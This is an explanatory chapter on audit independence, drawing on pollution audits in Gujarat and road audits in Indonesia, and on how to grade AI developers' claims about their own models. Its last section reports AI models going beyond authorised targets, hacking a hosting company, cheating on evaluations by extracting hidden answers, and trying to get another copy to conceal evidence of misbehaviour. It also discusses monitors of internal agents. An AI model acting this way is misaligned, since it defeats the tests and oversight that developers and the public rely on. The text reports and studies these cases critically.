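Thorough checks expose secrets, such as customers' data or the details of a security system. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board could receive the full findings, and the public could receive a redacted version. Readers of the redacted version can't examine the evidence, so they have to trust the checker and should want to know who appointed and paid the checker.

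### Wording the conclusion

Even an honest check can do harm if readers think it covered more than it did. Accountants try to prevent this by offering two levels of assurance, each with its own standard wording. Both concern material errors, meaning those large enough to change a reader's decision.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests enough evidence to make it unlikely that a material error has gone unnoticed. The accountant then gives a positive conclusion that, in their opinion, the figures are right in all material respects. An audit of a company's annual accounts normally aims for this level.

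For limited assurance, the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem odd, and tests the underlying records much less than in a full audit. The accountant then concludes only that nothing they saw suggests the figures are materially wrong. Half-yearly accounts and environmental reports often get only limited assurance.

Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability, but the difference between them matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in ten contains a material error, and that the fuller check catches nine in ten of these errors while the lighter check catches four in ten. A clean result from the fuller check then lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 1%, compared with about 6% for the lighter check.

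Reasonable assurance can also fail completely, as it did when EY approved Wirecard's accounts. The standard phrases describe how much work the accountant meant to do, but they don't show whether the evidence came directly from the bank or through the company.

Sometimes the checker can't get enough evidence to support a conclusion at either level. KPMG stated that it could not determine whether Wirecard's partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. On 28 April 2020, Wirecard (2020) announced: "Incriminating evidence for the public allegations of balance sheet forgery has not been identified." Someone who read only that sentence might have thought KPMG had cleared the company. Investors were less trusting, and the NZ Herald reports that the shares fell by 26%.

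To make such misreadings harder, the checker should write the summary as well as the full findings, and state in it what the check left out. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels partly for this reason. For the water company, a useful summary might read:

"We picked 60 of last year's 624 test results at random from the laboratory's own list, five for each reservoir. All 60 match the company's report. We asked the company for its alarm logs but did not receive them. We took no water samples, so we cannot say whether the laboratory's results are right, and we did not look for incidents that the tests would miss."

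## Choosing, paying and re-checking the auditor

In almost every industry, the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to go easy on the client. Measuring how often auditors do this is hard, because someone has to repeat their measurements independently. Researchers did so for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, and also tested a different way of hiring and paying the auditors.

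### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the ordinary system, the factory hired and paid the auditor.

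The High Court of Gujarat, which created the scheme, added safeguards that look strict. Audit teams need qualified staff and must renew their certificates every two years. A team can audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A firm that files an inaccurate report can lose its certificate.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that nobody involved thought the audit system worked. The regulator considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

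Low fees may explain why the reports were poor. Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and factories that disclosed their fee had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such low fees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

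A factory in this market wants to pass its audit at the lowest price. An auditor known for leniency attracts clients, and can charge less by not measuring anything.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

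- Random assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- Fixed pay from a central pool: the auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, which was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks: a back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already measured. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and repeated a random 20% of the readings. These colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
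- Pay for accuracy, from the second year: the quarter of auditors whose readings differed most from the back-checks received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed at 45,000.

Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading will rarely match the back-check exactly, but the differences should go in both directions. If each reading is equally likely to be above or below the back-check, the chance that at least nine of ten are below is about 1%. The comparisons should come from several factories, because readings from one factory on one day tend to be high or low together.

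Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning, so the comparison shows how they reported when they thought nobody would check.

### What the back-checks found

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

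The researchers compared eight pollutants in total. Combining their estimates gives these approximate shares:

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% | 29 percentage points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 percentage points |

Under the ordinary system, about 44% of the back-checks were over the limit. The audits put the figure 29 points lower, so they concealed roughly two-thirds of the violations. The reform cut false passes by about 80% but didn't end them. At the reformed factories, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

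Readings can cluster just below a limit for an innocent reason, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply, but then the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which may account for some of the difference between the audits and the back-checks. It doesn't explain why the back-checks also found more factories far below the limit. Auditors making up a number just under the limit for every factory would explain this, because they would hide the cleanest factories as well as the dirtiest.

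The improvement came from the same firms reporting more honestly, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit if it came from a factory under the reformed system. Choosing a reputable firm is therefore not enough if the firm still has incentives to be lenient.

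### Whether factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution measurements at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. At factories whose waste water got no further treatment, a common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

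Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories seem to have gone from extremely high pollution to high pollution.

This fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when they found pollution above ten times the limit. More accurate audits therefore mainly increased the risk of punishment for the worst polluters.

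The size of the fall is uncertain, partly because it depends on a few very dirty factories under the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers believe the extreme readings are genuine because other samples from the same factories were also very high. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per factory and brings benefits of $7,300.

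The reform also didn't solve the problem of missing audits. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the factories submitted no audit, with no clear difference between the two systems. Some had a good reason, such as having closed, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty factories under the ordinary system were avoiding audits.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, and 473 factories were too few to test its parts separately, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. A regulator that can afford only back-checks, or only random assignment, can't assume that this alone will achieve any of the effect.

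The evidence about individual parts of the reform is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed for those factories at the same time. Auditors working under the ordinary system also reported more accurately after one of their clients had a back-check, which suggests that the risk of a check improves accuracy on its own.

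The parts probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If auditors were assigned but paid less than the work cost, they would have to skip some of it.

The bonus also looks too small to have worked alone. The researchers estimated that visiting a factory and taking the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing so, but the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500 rupees. On these figures, an auditor who cared only about that year's income would have earned more by inventing the readings. Fear of losing future assignments or the certificate probably supplied the rest of the incentive, so a regulator who copies the bonus should also be ready to exclude bad auditors.

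3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in January 2015 to assign auditors randomly and have their work double-checked. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. A regulator could make this harder by changing the back-checkers regularly and sending a third laboratory to repeat a few of their measurements.

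### How many reports to re-check

A penalty for lying deters a manager only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. For an auditor, it helps to split the chance of being caught into two parts. Misreporting pays when:

gain > (chance of a check) × (chance that the check finds it) × (penalty)

Suppose an auditor gains 10 from a false report, the penalty is 50, and a check detects a false report half the time. The expected penalty is then the chance of a check × 0.5 × 50, or 25 times the chance of a check. For this to exceed the gain of 10, the regulator must check more than 40% of reports.

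Checking that many may be too expensive, but the regulator can change the other numbers instead:

| Situation | Share of reports the regulator must check |
|---|---|
| Gain 10, checks find 50%, penalty 50 | More than 40% |
| Checks find 80% | More than 25% |
| Penalty rises to 100 | More than 20% |
| Gain falls to 2 | More than 8% |
| Checks find only 15% | Even 100% is not enough |

Random assignment and fixed pay reduce what auditors gain by lying, because they have less reason to please a factory that can't hire or dismiss them. In this example, reducing the gain from 10 to 2 cuts the number of checks needed by four-fifths. The formula assumes that auditors know the odds and care only about money, but some would be honest without any checks, and others will underestimate the risk and lie anyway.

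### When extra checks achieve little

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat, comparing 480 factories where the regulator doubled its own rate of inspection with 480 others. The extra visits went to factories at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the factories with more inspections complied only slightly better.

When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers used a model to estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

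The deterrence condition probably explains this. The random visits mostly raised the chance of a check for factories that the regulator would hardly have punished anyway, and doubling the chance of a negligible penalty changes little. Officials seem unlikely to have undermined the experiment by ignoring what the extra visits found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) explains that nobody told the officials who decided on penalties whether an inspection report came from a factory in the group with extra visits, and that they treated similar findings alike. Letters reminding factories of their legal obligations had no detectable effect on pollution either.

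Random checks are still useful. Inspectors who visit only the factories they suspect can't tell how common violations are among the rest, and their suspicions may be wrong. (The researchers judged the Gujarat regulator's information about pollution to be poor.) It makes sense to choose some factories at random, to measure the overall violation rate and give every factory a chance of being inspected, and to choose the others based on where inspectors expect the worst violations.

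*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment on the effect of guaranteed audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in some of the villages learned that auditors would definitely check their project and read out the results at a public meeting.

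To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate the materials used. His team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. They built test roads to allow for materials normally lost during construction, then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

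The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages. Villages with worse scores for record-keeping also had more money missing, so the auditors weren't simply incompetent or corrupt. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but mostly procedural ones, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper tenders, which might be suspicious and yet didn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted.

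Once every project faces an audit, the only ways to strengthen deterrence are to find better evidence, raise the penalty or reduce the gain. Olken's results suggest that the penalty mattered. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, so that voters could impose a penalty even if prosecutors didn't. The estimates imply that only about 6% of spending was missing in those villages when they were audited.

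People can also shift to conduct that the auditors don't examine. The auditors in Indonesia didn't look at who got jobs on the road, and relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on it. Some may have been good workers, but Olken found that relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid jobs. An auditor should watch for changes just outside what a new check covers.

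An audit can weaken other checks too. Olken also tried sending villagers invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. These measures had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper that builds on the experiment, found that they substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect in audited villages. The researchers argue that people take less part in monitoring when they expect a credible official to do it. Since tips expose more frauds than external auditors do, an organisation that brings in auditors should make clear that it still needs warnings from staff.

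### Evidence from financial and supply-chain audits

In the United States, PCAOB inspectors review a selection of listed companies' audits each year and report those in which the audit firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The share of audits with such a deficiency could be used, with caution, to estimate how often client-paid audits fail.

But inspectors pick many of the audits because they look risky, so deficiencies can be far more common in inspected audits than in audits overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 audits are risky. If half of the risky audits and 10% of the others are deficient, there are 180 deficient audits, or 18%. If inspectors review 80 risky audits and 20 others, they will find about 42 deficient ones, or 42%. If they review fewer risky audits the next year, the deficiency rate among inspected audits will fall even if the auditors are no better.

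A deficient audit means that the auditor had too little evidence to say the company's accounts were right, though they may still be right. Inspectors mainly review the auditor's work and the evidence in the files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. An inspector might therefore miss a forged bank letter in a tidy file.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied supply-chain audits, in which inspectors check factories' working conditions for the brands that buy from them. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when they had visited the factory before. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more violations, as did teams that included women.

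The factories themselves could partly explain these differences. Suppliers with good working conditions may be more willing to pay for an audit, and factories may improve between visits. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they can't show what a second team would have found on the same day. The finding about payment is more convincing because the Gujarat experiment, which did have second measurements and random assignment, supports it.

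### Five ways to pay an auditor

| Who pays | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client | The money is easy to raise, and the auditor can learn the business over several years | The auditor may lose the client by reporting bad news |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single company controls the auditor's income | The industry may press for low fees or narrow audits |
| The state | Auditors can have legal powers and need no client's goodwill | Budgets may be small, and governments may not want bad news about their own services |
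| Philanthropists | Auditors can look into subjects that no client would pay for | The money may run out, and the organisation may refuse access |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk | The insurer has little interest in harm that its policy doesn't cover |

Who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as who pays. If water companies pay into a common fund but each picks its own auditor, the auditors will still compete for work by being lenient. If the regulator draws the auditor by lot and the company pays it a fixed fee directly, most of that competition disappears.

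The Gujarat experiment didn't test an industry levy, because the central pool included money that the researchers had raised for the study. Auditing the 233 factories under the reformed system at 45,000 rupees each would cost about 10.5 million rupees a year, or $210,000 at the study's exchange rate, plus the cost of back-checks. A textile business can probably afford the audit fee of about $900, but factories that went to court to abolish a cheaper audit might well resist it.

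State funding frees auditors from having to please a client, but it doesn't guarantee enough checks, as the 4% audit rate in Indonesia shows. A government may also prefer not to test its own claims.

With philanthropic funding, the audited organisation doesn't pay the auditor, but an auditor without legal powers still needs its permission to enter. Evaluators of AI systems can face this problem even when the developer doesn't pay them. An organisation that can refuse to renew access has much the same power over an auditor as one that can refuse to renew a contract.

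Insurers have a direct financial interest in accuracy, but only up to the amount they cover. Suppose a policy covers the water company's liability up to £10 million, and contaminated water could cause £100 million of harm. The insurer has a financial reason to pay for checks that protect its £10 million, but not to care about the other £90 million. It may also keep the results private and raise the premium, leaving the water company's customers unaware of the problem.

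### The case for letting clients pay

Client-paid auditing is so common that it would be surprising if it had no merits. Its defenders rely on reputation, liability and expertise.

An auditor's signature is valuable only if readers trust it. Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients who each pay £1 million a year. If it approves one client's false accounts to keep the fee, and exposure would drive away all the clients, then at any risk of exposure above 1% the firm loses more on average than it gains. Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron shows that such losses can happen.

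It also shows that the threat doesn't always work. The partner in charge of a large client may depend on that client for most of their income, so they can benefit from a decision that harms the firm. Reputation also matters only if the people reading the reports care about accuracy. In Gujarat the regulator mostly ignored the reports, so factories had little reason to pay extra for a trusted auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even there, but this wasn't enough to make ordinary reports reliable.

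They suggest that reputation may work better in markets with only a few large auditors, but add that in recent American history this has not been enough without oversight. They also cite some relevant evidence from credit ratings, whose accuracy investors certainly care about. One comparison covered companies rated both by an agency they paid and by one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

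Auditors have more reason to be careful if investors can sue them or regulators can ban them, but how much more also depends on the chance of discovery. If only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated, the penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter an auditor, even if every exposed fraud leads to a successful case against the auditor. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, but they had little to fear because nobody repeated their measurements under the ordinary system.

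The strongest part of the case is that an auditor may need a year or more to understand a large bank's accounts, and would waste much of that effort if a lottery reassigned them every year. Duflo and colleagues accept this, and suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where the work is complex. Familiarity has a drawback, if Short and colleagues' findings about repeat visits are right, but an auditor assigned for a fixed term at least doesn't have to worry about contract renewal.

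Making clients change auditors regularly is a weaker remedy, because the client still chooses the next one. Three former heads of the SEC supported compulsory rotation when Congress was reforming American auditing in 2002, but it did not become law. Gujarat already required clients to change auditors at least every three years, but auditors there still reported readings just below the legal limit.

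Where the client has to pay, a regulator can remove some of the auditor's reasons to be lenient. It could require the client to pay the whole fee before the audit starts, so that the client can't withhold money over a bad result. (In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment.) It could also set a minimum fee that covers the work, and bar clients from dismissing an auditor in the middle of a term without its permission. Most importantly, someone chosen by neither the client nor the auditor should repeat a random share of the measurements and publish how far the auditor's results differed. Readers could then judge auditors by their accuracy, and honest firms could advertise their record.

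## Reading AI developers' reports on their own systems

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a great deal about what their models can do and how safe they are. But the company that trained the model has often also designed the test, run it and written up the result. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

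### What developers publish

| Type of report | What the developer describes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The tests, risks and safeguards of one model, at its release | The card that comes with a new Claude or GPT model |
| Safety framework | Which dangerous abilities it will test for, and what it will do if a model has them | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Risk report | Why it believes the risk from its current models is acceptable | Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 |
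| Measure of internal AI use | How much of its own research and engineering AI does | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index |

A safety framework consists mostly of promises, but readers need it to understand the reports, because it sets the thresholds that the reports refer to.

OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers should check which one a claim refers to.

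The newer framework also sets out who does what. OpenAI runs the tests, and its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Senior managers can propose changes to the framework, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. Important changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI promises to publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input, so a reader can't assume that it did.

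These reports can also be out of date. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI decides every six months whether its report on the most capable ones needs an update. It doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder of the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic has let METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, review several of its risk reports. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. For one review, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

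### A procedure for grading a claim

A system card can contain hundreds of claims, and no reader can investigate them all. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Who measured it? Look for the people who ran the test and scored it, since a developer may quote an outside organisation's benchmark but run it in-house.
2. By what definition? Words such as "leads", "solves" and "safe" need a rule that says what counts.
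3. Can an outsider repeat it? That takes access to the model, the test and the settings.
4. What did the developer leave out? Common omissions are the number of attempts, the failed runs and the range of uncertainty.
5. Has the yardstick moved since the last report? If the test, the settings or the threshold has changed, the old and new figures don't form a trend.

A claim is *checked* if an outsider measured it using a definition readers can see. It is *repeatable* if the developer measured it but published enough for someone else to try to repeat the measurement. Any other claim is *asserted*, because readers have only the developer's word for it. A claim drops one grade if the developer left out something important or changed the measure.

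On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reported results from a new test that it built after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time.

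This claim is asserted, because OpenAI built the model and the test and scored the results. A reader needs to know how many attempts produced no violations. By the 3/n rule, no violations in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 10%, whereas none in 3,000 would put the upper limit at 0.1%. It would also help to know whether Astra was running without safeguards, since OpenAI's sentence mentions this only for Sol.

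Even if a model shows no misbehaviour in thousands of attempts, it may be well behaved or it may be hiding its misbehaviour. METR (2026) found that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra may be better behaved than Sol, but a test that OpenAI wrote and ran can't settle which explanation is right.

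### Two scores on one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game. A foundation called ARC Prize runs the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model had reached the top of the test with 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that figure and also a lower one, 62.7%.

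Both are correct. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

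| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are each harness's best, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

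ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. Someone choosing a model may care more about the Provider Adapter score, because customers can have those features too. Only the Standard score is suitable for comparing Astra with its rivals or predecessors.

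Many people compared scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, recounts how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had printed the comparison itself. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score, which is still a very large improvement.

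OpenAI had argued for the more generous harness before it had Astra's score to promote. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that Sol also scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning. That makes it less likely that OpenAI chose the harness just to make Astra look better, and it confirms that comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress.

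Both scores count as checked under the procedure because ARC Prize ran the tests, using games it doesn't fully publish. A reader who quotes either score has to name the harness. The claim that Astra is more efficient than people needs the same care. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this was in the Provider Adapter harness. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up.

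### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Tests like ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that finding out requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders can't collect such evidence without a developer's cooperation, so the developer's definitions and scoring deserve particular attention.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than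 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure:

1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude researched how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved.
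4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

A model from the same family therefore collected the evidence about Claude's work and graded it. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a human directed the work, which is hard to tell from a Slack thread. Suppose the true shares were 10% at AL4 and 80% at AL3, and the rater mistakenly rated one in five of the AL3 tasks as AL4. The published figure for AL4 would be 10% + 16% = 26%.

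A bias like this would affect the trend less. If the rater had made the same mistake in February, a result below 1% would mean that less than 5% of the work was at AL3 then, so the growth since would still be large. The direction of change is therefore more believable than the level, as long as Anthropic used the same rater and equally good records for both months. As an easy back-check, people outside the team could rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often their ratings matched Claude's.

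Until then, the 26% is an unverified claim. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has called the index a prototype and plans to publish its measurements regularly. Raj reports that the company also intends to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

The numbers lost some of their meaning in press coverage. Scripps News reported that 90% of Anthropic's research "involves Claude in some capacity", a much weaker claim than 90% at AL3 or above. It also said that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring. According to Raj, safety work of all kinds received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one sample week in July, and about 12% of the part that AI was driving.

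Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises the roughly 30,000 AI agents at work on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and humans see around 50 of them. The low blocking rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour. To tell which, a reader would need the monitor's detection rate, as with hospital incident counts. Testers could estimate this rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops.

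### When an independent measurement settles little

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It gives a model over 100 software tasks that take skilled people anywhere from a few minutes to about a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three very different answers:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
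|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

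Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks, solving 6 honestly, cheating on 9 and failing 5. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 75% if it counts cheating as success, and 55% if it excludes those attempts, leaving 11. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so whether it is above or below ten hours depends entirely on how METR scores cheating.

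Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, and an employer would not accept the result. But it might have done the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that by the usual method Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from a competitor.

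METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion is therefore only partly independent, even though METR ran its own tests. By November the difficulty was more general, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

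### When the yardstick moves

A developer can change its own safety rules as well as its tests. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had eased the policy to avoid slowing its development. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

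A serious argument for this condition is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones take the lead and the public may be no safer. But a promise to pause is most useful when competitors are close behind, because companies are then most tempted to cut corners, and the new wording releases Anthropic from its promise in that situation. Either way, "Anthropic complied with its policy" meant something different after February 2026, so a reader can't treat compliance before and after that date as one continuous record.

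The evidence for a safety claim can also change. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be very informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members' opinions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises that survey.

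METR (2026) objected to the sample size, how Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". With so few people, even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence. If 15 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 18% of the workforce could still have disagreed with them.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A claim can therefore be right even when the report doesn't justify it.

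Developers sometimes also adapt a public measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic calculates its own version, probably from a larger set that includes internal tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared the two for a model called Claude Mythos. On Anthropic's version, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two, but outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch's version. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks and that Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If so, both may be accurate, but a reader shouldn't put scores from both on one graph.

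### Admissions that cost the developer something

A statement deserves more belief if it hurts whoever makes it. Before relying on this rule, a reader should check that the statement did hurt them and that outsiders didn't already know the information in it.

OpenAI's dealings with METR over its model Sol are a fairly good example. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including some in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, and METR published the information. METR could probably have reported Sol's cheating in METR's own tests anyway, because Sol was public, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the internal incidents without being told. OpenAI separately disclosed six other incidents in September, but a status report can't show how many it did not disclose.

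Anthropic's statements about its own pace are harder to interpret than a plain admission, although they look like one. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A company preparing to sell shares might seem to have a financial reason not to play down its progress.

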